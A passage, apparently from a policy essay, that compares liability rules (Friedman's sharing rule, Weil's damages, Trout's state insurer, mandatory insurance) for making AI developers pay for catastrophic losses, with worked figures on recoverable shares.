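| Friedman's sharing rule | Its part of the loss, up to its assets | Taxes every party's contribution to the risk | High, because courts must compare contributions |

If a rich developer causes a $20 billion disaster, letting strangers sue achieves most of what is needed without a new agency. A developer with $1 billion would also need insurance. Requiring it to carry $20 billion of cover, about the most Trout thinks insurers could provide, would raise the recoverable share of losses from 5 to 100 per cent. For a $1 trillion disaster, the same policy would raise that share only from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent.

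Only Weil's damages and Trout's state insurer could make a developer pay for losses far beyond its assets, and both require an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A court would make that estimate after an accident, using the developer's documents and testimony from opposing experts. The state insurer would usually have less evidence, but it would also charge careless developers that had avoided an accident.
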